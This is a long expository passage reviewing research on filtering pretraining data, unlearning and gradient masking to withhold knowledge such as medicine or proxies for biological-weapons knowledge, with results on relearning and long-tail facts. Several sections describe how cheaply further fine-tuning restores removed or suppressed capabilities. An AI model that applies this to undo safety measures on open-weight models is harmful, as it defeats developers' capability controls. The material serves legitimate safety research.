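Filtering made the models worse at predicting medical text. To express this as a single number, Rathi and Radford worked out how little training an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. Let $C_f$ be the compute, or amount of calculation, used to train a filtered model, and $L_f(C_f)$ its loss on medical text. From the losses of unfiltered models of several sizes, they estimated the compute $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model has the same loss:

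$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f).$$

For the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so that unfiltered model would have roughly 20 million parameters.

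These factors are much larger than the corresponding differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 would raise the loss by about 56%, and cutting it by a factor of 30 would raise it by about 19%.

Document filtering did less damage because medical words are scattered through text on other subjects. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier labelled just 18% of documents as medical, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting those documents would discard a lot of non-medical text, yet at least 19% of the original documents would remain with more than a tenth of their tokens medical.

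The exam results are more informative about detail than prediction loss, which also depends on style and vocabulary. Rathi and Radford trained the models to answer multiple-choice questions and tested them on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, two sets of medical exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance. They also scored around chance when the researchers skipped the question-answering training and took the answer text with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Filtering did no noticeable harm on subjects outside biology and medicine.

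Partial knowledge can raise a multiple-choice score, so chance-level scores are evidence against much partial knowledge as well as full knowledge. The evidence is limited because exam questions are hard for small models. Rathi and Radford say they had to train reasonably large models to get any signal from existing tests. A model could also know a few facts and still score near chance on average.

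They also gave the models health questions from HealthSearchQA, of the kind people type into search engines, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made answers three to four times less likely to be coherent or relevant. The paper reports a tenfold fall in factually correct answers in one place and a fall of up to twentyfold in another. An answer could count as correct without addressing the question, so even true but irrelevant statements had become rare. Answers to general instructions were about as good as without filtering.

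Some of the wrong answers were fluent. Asked how adults get botulism, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with masking answered, "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism." The sentence has the right form for explaining what causes a problem, but the model evidently had not learned what kind of problem botulism is. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal used the everyday meaning of "cold", describing it as "a lack of heat".

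The masked model gave only generic advice on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, suggesting that the patient eat well and exercise. By contrast, the model trained with document filtering said that botulism is caused by *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria*. Those are the wrong bacteria, but they do cause food poisoning, so the model still had some medical knowledge. These are single answers to a handful of randomly chosen questions, so they are more useful for illustrating the scores than for ranking the training methods.

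Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not change scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. Biology text is similar to medical text, so the filter probably removed some of it by mistake. Models may also learn some biology from medical text, in which case even a perfect filter would lower biology scores somewhat.

### Telling medicine apart without knowing any

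Although the filtered models could not answer medical questions, their internal states still separated medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe to each model, using about two million tokens labelled as medical or non-medical. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered baseline. The gap was larger for small models trained with token filtering, but it closed as the models grew.

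The researchers also tested a finer distinction by fitting probes to tell neurology from infectious disease in text from medRxiv, an online archive of medical papers. Models trained with token filtering did much worse on this task than the baseline, and worse than models trained with document filtering. The same models could tell either specialty from non-medical text about as well as the baseline could.

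Rathi and Radford propose that the probe detects the difference between tokens their models trained on and tokens they did not. If so, a model can identify medical text just because it is unfamiliar, without any medical knowledge. Similarly, someone who has never learned Finnish can easily tell a Finnish newspaper from an English one, but can't sort the Finnish articles into politics and sport.

The explanation fits token removal especially well. Unless the classifier misses it, a word such as "nitisinone" never enters the model during training, so training hardly adjusts the parameters that represent it. The explanation fits masking less well, because the word still appears in the model's input. But unfamiliar words can't be the whole explanation in either case. The classifier labels phrases as well as technical terms, and some of the words it labels are familiar from other text, such as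 "insert" in "insert the catheter" from everyday writing and "virus" from pages about computer security. The model would also have to react to unfamiliar combinations of words, and Rathi and Radford did not isolate the mechanism.

The comparison of specialties used models with only 61 million parameters. Larger models might narrow that gap too, as they did in the comparison of medical and non-medical text. The result still shows that a model can recognize a topic without learning much about it. A model can identify a passage as medical but do poorly at identifying which branch of medicine it belongs to, let alone which drug treats the disease it describes.

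### Reading medicine compared with never reading it

Masking and removal both exclude the same words from what the model is trained to predict, but only masking leaves them in the text it reads. Comparing the two is therefore the closest available test of whether a model learns the details of a subject it reads about but never has to write about.

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers from PubMed each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on such papers. One of the models had learned medicine normally and then undergone an unlearning method called RMU. RMU changes a trained model so that medical text produces an internal state close to a random one, while the state for other text stays much as it was.

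At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the unlearned model, the masked model needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

| Treatment | Medical words as targets | Medical words as context | Medical text needed to catch up (unlearning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after normal training | Yes | Yes | 1 |
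| Document filtering | Only in the documents kept | Only in the documents kept | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | Only where the classifier missed them | Yes | 3 |
| Token removal | Only where the classifier missed them | Only where the classifier missed them | 13 |

Reversing removal therefore took about $13/3 \approx 4.3$ times as much medical text as reversing masking. If both factors are rounded to the nearest whole number, the true ratio is between about 3.6 and 5.4. Reading medical words without predicting them seems to help a model learn medicine faster later.

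The masked model's head start in fine-tuning may come from medical vocabulary and phrasing rather than medical facts. During training, it used words like "nitisinone" to predict the unmasked text around them. It may have learned that nitisinone is something people take without learning why they take it. The model trained with removal has to learn almost from nothing how such words are used in a sentence and what sort of words follow them. Much of a medical paper's loss depends on vocabulary and phrasing, so this head start could save a lot of fine-tuning.

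Mistakes by the classifier may also explain part of the ratio. Suppose it misses "nitisinone" in one passage but catches "alkaptonuria" a few words earlier. Under masking, the model still reads the disease's name before it has to predict the drug, so it learns the link between them. Under removal, a placeholder replaces the disease's name, so the model learns much less from the same mistake. Masking would then be easier to undo because the model learns more from leaked targets, even if it learned nothing about the treatment from the masked words.

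The near-chance exam scores suggest that the masked model had few facts it could use immediately. It may still have stored facts that questions didn't elicit, like the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite but not answer questions about. A fine-tuning test could distinguish these possibilities if it measured knowledge of specific facts instead of average loss. Researchers could insert invented treatments into the masked text, fine-tune the model on medical papers that never mention them, and then ask about them. If the masked model did better than a model trained with that text removed, it must have stored the treatments when it was trained on the masked text.

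The ratio also comes from one model size and one subject. For every type of model, larger versions needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute, and RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. The factors at 1.8 billion parameters may therefore not hold for much larger models.

RMU also shows that a high loss can be misleading. The unlearned model's loss on medical text started about three times as high as that of the model trained with removal, but dropped steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models' losses fell gradually, as one would expect if they had to learn medicine instead of regaining access to it.

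### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer who removes a subject from training may still want the model to decline questions about it rather than give wrong answers, such as that social media causes botulism. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models they had trained to refuse health questions in a single sentence, while still answering general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They ran the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

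The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing general instructions notably more often. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline and did not refuse general instructions. The model trained with document filtering refused general instructions nearly as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic.

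The document-filtered model's failure depended partly on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with one special token instead of a sentence, it refused few general instructions and lagged only slightly behind the others. The model trained with removal again refused clearly more health questions than the baseline, while the model trained with masking refused about as many as the baseline.

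These results are relevant to a model that sees a topic only in questions it must refuse, because the model trained with removal refused health questions more often than one that had learned medicine. Rathi and Radford argue that refusal here only requires the model to detect that it has no answer. However, the two kinds of question were easy to tell apart, and distinguishing health questions from questions about animal diseases or biochemistry would be a harder test.

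Work on abusive language seems to point the other way. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models worse at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text separated toxicity from other properties more cleanly in their internal states, and methods for suppressing toxic output worked better on them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models recognise abuse better after reading it, even if they are never trained to write it.

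Even if filtering out abuse makes a model worse at recognising abuse, filtering out medicine may not make it worse at recognising medicine. Rathi and Radford think the two cases differ because toxicity lies in how people use words that also appear in harmless text. "Go back where you came from" can be abuse or directions to a lost driver. A model trained only on harmless text knows every word in that sentence, so it has no unfamiliar words to use as a clue and needs to have seen abusive uses to recognise them. A question about homogentisic acid and nitisinone does offer that clue, because a model trained without medical text has hardly met those words in any setting.

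The comparison of neurology with infectious disease supports this account. Both specialties were missing from training, so the filtered models could not use unfamiliarity to tell them apart, and they did badly, as models do on toxicity when they have seen little of it. The account predicts that filtering will harm recognition only a little when the model must distinguish a missing subject from everything else. The harm should be large when the distinction is within the missing subject or involves words that the model knows from other uses.

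Rathi and Radford point out that filtering does not allow fine control over several unwanted domains at once. A developer might remove all virology from the training data and later want the model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous but help a student with the symptoms of measles. The model would have to tell these requests apart without having learned about either subject.

The account explains the poor result for document filtering less well. Probes could still separate medical tokens from others in the models trained on filtered documents, so the information was available inside them, but fine-tuning on refusals in prose failed to make good use of it. This counts against the argument that the remaining documents leave medical words half familiar, so that neither familiarity nor knowledge distinguishes them from other words.

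### Medicine that gets past the filter

A filtered model may still learn some medicine from words that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford could not check billions of tokens by hand, so they began labelling them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject. They applied it to Gemma 2, an openly available model from Google, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly. To cover whole phrases, they also labelled a token if one feature responded at all and a neighbouring token already had the label.

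They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels across the training data. It uses the text on both sides of a token, which it needs to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. Its error rate on test data was about 11%, though the labels used to measure it also contained mistakes.

To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ and each label flips with probability $r$, the error rate becomes

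$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

With $a = 0.89$, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first additional errors weakened filtering a great deal, and later ones had less effect. We would expect this if a model learns a lot from a small amount of leaked medical text and further leaks mostly repeat it, though the experiment measured only total loss.

A developer can compensate by labelling tokens as medical even on weak evidence. This removes nearly all the medicine along with much harmless text, but large models can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering moved the results closer to the best available combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. It also lowered performance on all subjects at any given model size, so the developer has to spend more on training.

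Even with perfect labels, some text that helps a model answer medical questions would stay in the training data, because the classifier identifies only tokens that contain medical knowledge. General biochemistry, for example, can help without containing any.

Rathi and Radford also trained models normally at first and began masking medical tokens only later. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective than masking from the start. The remaining 60% of training did not erase what the models had learned early, even though they no longer had to predict medical words.

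GPT-2 is an older example of a subject that survived filtering. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes removing non-English pages from the model's training data. A later check found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte collection, or one part in 4,000. Much of it was in snippets on English pages, such as a French saying beside its English meaning. A filter that removes only whole pages keeps these snippets, just as document filtering keeps a medical sentence in an article about farming.

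GPT-2 learned some French from those snippets. Radford and colleagues tested its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several early systems that had learned to translate without paired examples but was below the 33.5 of the best such system at the time. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list.

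GPT-2 was therefore better at reading French than at writing it. Its strong English partly explains this, because a rough grasp of a French sentence may be enough if the model can supply fluent English. Writing French requires knowing French words and grammar, and the model got little practice with these from a few megabytes of French text.

A model may also learn a language more easily than a set of unrelated facts from stray text left in the training data. Each French snippet helps the model understand others that share its words and grammar, whereas a sentence about nitisinone does little to help it learn the treatment for another disease.

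Larger models should pick up rarer leaks, since the threshold frequency falls as models grow. Rathi and Radford nevertheless found that the slowdown from filtering grew with model size. Both can be true because the slowdown is measured against ordinary training. A large filtered model may learn more stray medical facts than a small one and still fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, which learns far more from the full text.

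A developer who wants to withhold one dangerous procedure needs to know whether the model has learned it, and can't determine that from a relative measure. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs, which might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that get through the filter. Such models might also learn it after deployment from a few documents supplied by a search tool, and filtering the training data would not prevent that.

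## Removal before learning compared with removal after learning

In Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine, a model that learned the subject and then had it removed by unlearning needed less further training to regain it than any model trained on filtered text. Unlearning requires much less training than filtering because it starts from a finished model, whereas filtering means training from the beginning. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on whether suppressed knowledge differs in practice from knowledge that never formed.

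### What a low score leaves open

Suppose three models answer four-option questions about alkaptonuria, and each gets a quarter of them right, the score expected from guessing. The first was never trained on text about the disease. The second learned about it, but its developers then changed its parameters to disrupt its processing of such text. The third also learned about it, but its developers then trained it to answer these questions at random. Yet a little more training on other diseases might restore the second and third models' ability to name nitisinone, a drug for alkaptonuria, while it could not teach the first model that name.

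*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods which alter a model's parameters assume that its answers to test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. An unlearning procedure $U$ has removed a fact from the parameters $\theta$ only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

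where $Y$ is the answer and $I$ is mutual information, the quantity that Gu and colleagues used to define capacity. Imagine that alkaptonuria had turned out to respond to a different drug, and that the model had learned that drug's name instead. If someone who inspected the parameters after unlearning could tell better than chance which name the model had learned, the procedure has left information behind. The standard applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

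Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, and linear probes are not a reliable substitute. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the medical experiments, even though cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge.

The amount of training a model needs to relearn a subject is more informative, but it is still an imperfect measure. The extra training may teach the model the test answers, and no particular amount of training separates recovering a fact from learning it anew. A useful comparison is a model of the same size that never trained on the subject. If the unlearned model needs much less training to reach the same score, it kept something that helps, though not necessarily the facts themselves.

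### Facts that return after unlearning

Deeb and Roger randomly split the facts a developer wants removed into two groups. They trained the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other, to avoid reteaching the answers being tested. The facts had to be independent, so that learning the dates of some historical events, for instance, would not reveal the dates of others. If accuracy on the second group rose, the model must still have held those facts.

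They mostly used a version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, with 8 billion parameters. It had learned three of their sets of facts in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a public test that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. They tried RMU, a method that raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low elsewhere, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they adjusted each method so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

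$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after further training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the knowledge from pretraining. This overstates the recovery a little, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points that reflect knowledge, or about 80% of what the method was supposed to remove. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material to be kept dropped to 25%, further training brought back much of the unwanted knowledge.

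The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A rate that low may mean that the model recovered almost none of the birthdays. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after the same further training, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, complete removal would also give a rate of roughly 30%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Experiments that insert facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes facts learned in pretraining.

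A low recovery rate would not prove that a method had removed the facts, however. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a similar case by building a model that hid particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the other hidden birthdays to 83%, so the test still detected the hidden knowledge, at least in that artificial case.

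### Forgetting that stays where it was taught

Unlearning can also fail in the opposite way, by affecting only the examples the developer used. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on questions paired with random answers to make them forget a skill. The models gave near-random answers to those questions, but how far the forgetting extended to other questions depended on the task.

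For entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, the forgetting spread to new examples. But the models still correctly answered new science questions and new common-sense questions about the physical world, even ones very similar to those in the training set. Models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to give random answers on entailment.

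Task difficulty did not predict whether forgetting would spread. Forgetting spread somewhat more when the model was less confident at the start and when its internal states varied less across the training examples, but both were weak predictors. A developer who trained a model to give wrong answers to a hundred questions about alkaptonuria could not assume that it would also answer a new question about the disease incorrectly.

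Zhang (2025), in a thesis with the same title, adds that linear probes could still perform the tasks reliably from the models' internal states, even where forgetting had spread. The models had evidently lost the ability to turn what they represented into answers. This result is about skills with a few possible labels, so it can't show how much detail about individual facts survives.

Refusal training does even less to the underlying knowledge. Developers may train the model on examples of requests followed by refusals, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate model learns which answers people prefer and training favours the answers it scores highly. Making a refusal more likely lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the parameters still link alkaptonuria to nitisinone. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Capability Control Should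 be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that both methods mainly suppress capabilities instead of removing them.

### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering the training data with suppressing knowledge later, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The knowledge targeted for removal was biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, as measured by the biology part of WMDP.

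Their filter began with a list of technical terms. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used selected text. The weaker version treated the main stage in the same way, but in the final stage it passed suspicious documents to a small classifier, which rejected 4.96% of all documents. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

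A multiple-choice test can also make a model seem to know more than it does. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately.

The filtered models scored at chance on the test with hidden options. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that unwanted text no longer produces its usual internal state. Filtering did not appear to lower scores for common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

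The methods differed more clearly after further training. O'Brien and colleagues continued training the models on text about the withheld subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than the models treated after pretraining. Other researchers had generally undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

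Training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text gives even better evidence of what each method had removed. This training quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the withheld biology. The Wikipedia text was not about that biology, so it could hardly have taught the models treated with circuit breaking what they now answered, and they must have had the knowledge all along.

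O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents with false information about the withheld subject. The models learned slightly more slowly in later training, but the false documents often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, the documents helped the models recognise plausible answers without teaching them correct facts, which is another reason to be careful with multiple-choice scores.

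Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Although they had never learned the facts, they had learned to find answers in a passage, and filtering out a single subject would not remove that skill. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages. None of the combined defenses remained effective when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the abstract.

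### Knowledge that a developer can cut out

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which trains a model on all the text but steers what it learns about one subject into parameters that the developer later deletes.

A language model is a stack of similar layers, each with parts called attention heads and a larger set of other units. The developer reserves a few heads and units in every layer for the unwanted subject, then trains the model differently on three groups of text: passages that a classifier confidently labels as unwanted, passages that it confidently labels as acceptable, and everything else.

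| Training text | How the model reads it | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | With the whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as acceptable | With the reserved parameters set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | With the whole network | All |

For an unwanted passage, the developer computes the gradient for every parameter as usual and then replaces it with zero outside the reserved set:

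$$\nabla_\theta = \{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\; 0\}.$$

A sentence about nitisinone can then change only the reserved parameters, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$. The rest of the network learns to work without these parameters by training on the acceptable passages. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This method has an advantage over filtering when the classifier misses some of the unwanted text. If the labels were perfect, filtering would do the same job more simply. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled passages on that subject also mostly change those parameters, even though the training method doesn't require this. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients that different passages produced.

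The researchers measured the benefit by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the missed text had, in effect, reached the remaining parameters. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leaked share also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that range is far too narrow to say much about current models.

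For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. SGTM needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

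Shilov and colleagues then measured how much further training brought each model's loss on biology back to that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model had learned biology during training, yet restoring its biology knowledge took as much further training as it did in a model that had read hardly any biology. The timing of removal therefore seems to matter less than where the knowledge was stored. RMU leaves in place a network that trained on biology throughout, whereas SGTM deletes the parameters where most of that learning took place. As in the medical experiments, however, the measure is average loss, and the models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of specific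 knowledge such as WMDP.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further by adding a small removable module to the network for each subject. The subjects tested were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. When half of the training data had no labels, 800-million-parameter models trained on filtered data were about as good at the withheld subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while models with the relevant modules removed were about as good as one 60% of the way through. An unlearning method applied to a finished model again did worst, because a small amount of further training reversed most of its effect.

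### Whether larger models stay ignorant

With complete labels, Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the withheld subjects as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford had seen the same trend with medicine. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which it can learn from other text, while a large model's improvement comes more from learning the subject itself, which filtering prevents. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and their test of relearning used the same small amount of text for every model, so larger models relearned from a smaller fraction of the text they had trained on.

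*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) looked for the trend outside ordinary language. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. The researchers trained these models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

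Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on others. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. On one task, predicting the effects of changes to a protein, the filtered models improved with size only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, and by the same amount for other proteins.

Further training on the withheld data restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. The computing time cost more for larger models, but less than 80 dollars even for the largest. Larger models also needed more text, because they had more to catch up on. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need less, since they learn more from each example.

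That seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, who found that larger filtered models needed less further training relative to their original training. The difference may come partly from how the two studies scaled their models. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so a model that needed more tokens to recover also needed a larger share of its original training. When the original training grows with the model, the number of tokens needed for recovery can rise while the share falls. The protein results also come from a single run for each model.

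Maiwald and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to *Deep Ignorance* and estimate that reversing its filter would cost less than 100 dollars of computing. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, but they think the text may be harder to obtain than the computing time. They point out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars. How hard the text is to obtain depends on the subject. Anyone can find medical textbooks, and most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so a filter on either adds little difficulty beyond the retraining itself. A filter on knowledge that few people have written down could be much harder to reverse.

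The amount of training needed to relearn removed knowledge matters in itself mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues see slow relearning chiefly as evidence that the knowledge is absent, and therefore that no clever prompt will extract it.

### Objections to filtering

A model might infer filtered-out information from the text that remains. Siddiqui and colleagues raise this problem, and add that a filter has to find nearly all the text that gives rise to a capability. Some details are easier to infer than others. A model that knows general biochemistry might infer a kind of treatment for alkaptonuria, but not the arbitrary name "nitisinone". O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from tendencies such as toxicity,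 which need no precise knowledge and which filtering does not reliably prevent.

The protein models partly support this reply. When the researchers withheld only some groups of viral proteins, performance suffered mainly on those groups, so the models depended on having seen closely related data. But further training on only the permitted proteins restored part of the models' ability to predict the effects of changes. None of the models in these experiments was built to reason at length before answering, so they are weak evidence about what a current leading model could work out.

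Search tools raise a different problem because they can put the missing text into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, such as the name of a drug, but less so for scattered or technical material that a person could find but not understand, since the filtered models were good at answering questions about passages they had never learned from. A developer that runs a filtered model on its own servers could use this ability by connecting the model to a restricted database only for approved users.

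That also partly answers the complaint that filtering deprives legitimate users of useful knowledge. A model trained without any text about nitisinone can't help a doctor who asks about the drug, and filters remove plenty of harmless text as well. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Training the knowledge back in later may not work as well as including it from the start.

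Shilov and colleagues propose keeping two versions from one training run, a complete model for trusted users and a version without the reserved parameters for everyone else. Roland and colleagues' modules give finer control because a developer can switch each subject on or off separately. In their experiments with five combinations of subjects, their approach took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. They concede that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily, as vaccine research and the study of dangerous viruses do. They also have not tested whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

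### What developers say about their own models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues collected such statements and found that none explained precisely what material the developer had filtered, how much of it there was, how the developer had filtered it or how anyone had checked the result. Researchers at Anthropic did publish an experiment that year on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Roland and colleagues describe this filtering as highly effective.

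Maiwald and colleagues say filtering is widely used in production models in 2026, but they cite reports from 2024 and 2025, including those on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. Developers of open biological models have been more specific about what they remove. For Evo 2, a model of genomes, they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. For the protein model ESM3-open, they left out a large set of viral proteins.

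## Tests of released models on rare subjects

Tests of released models involve far larger systems than the biography experiments did, and they use facts that people actually ask about. But researchers usually have to estimate how common a subject was in training, because few developers publish their training text.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, mostly used models whose training text was public so that they could count the documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with an entity linker, a program that tags each mention of a person, place or thing with a standard identifier. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

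Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in which a question's two key names appeared together, but a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. They read one of these documents for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Their counts are therefore too high, but counting documents that mention just one of the names was worse. Those counts didn't predict whether models would answer correctly when the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

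Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters.

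To check whether questions about rare subjects are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at the answers of people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why models did worse on them.

The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the original model had already done badly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text and made the second model slightly worse in general, which may account for part of the drop.

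### A forecast that scale would not be enough

Kandpal and colleagues then asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay close to a straight line. If that line continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of $10^{15}$. They didn't expect more varied training data to help much, because subjects that were rare in one large text collection were usually rare in the others.

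Later tests support the trend behind this forecast. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports tests of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on increasingly obscure questions. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not clearly score higher than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that depends more on reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month over a similar period.

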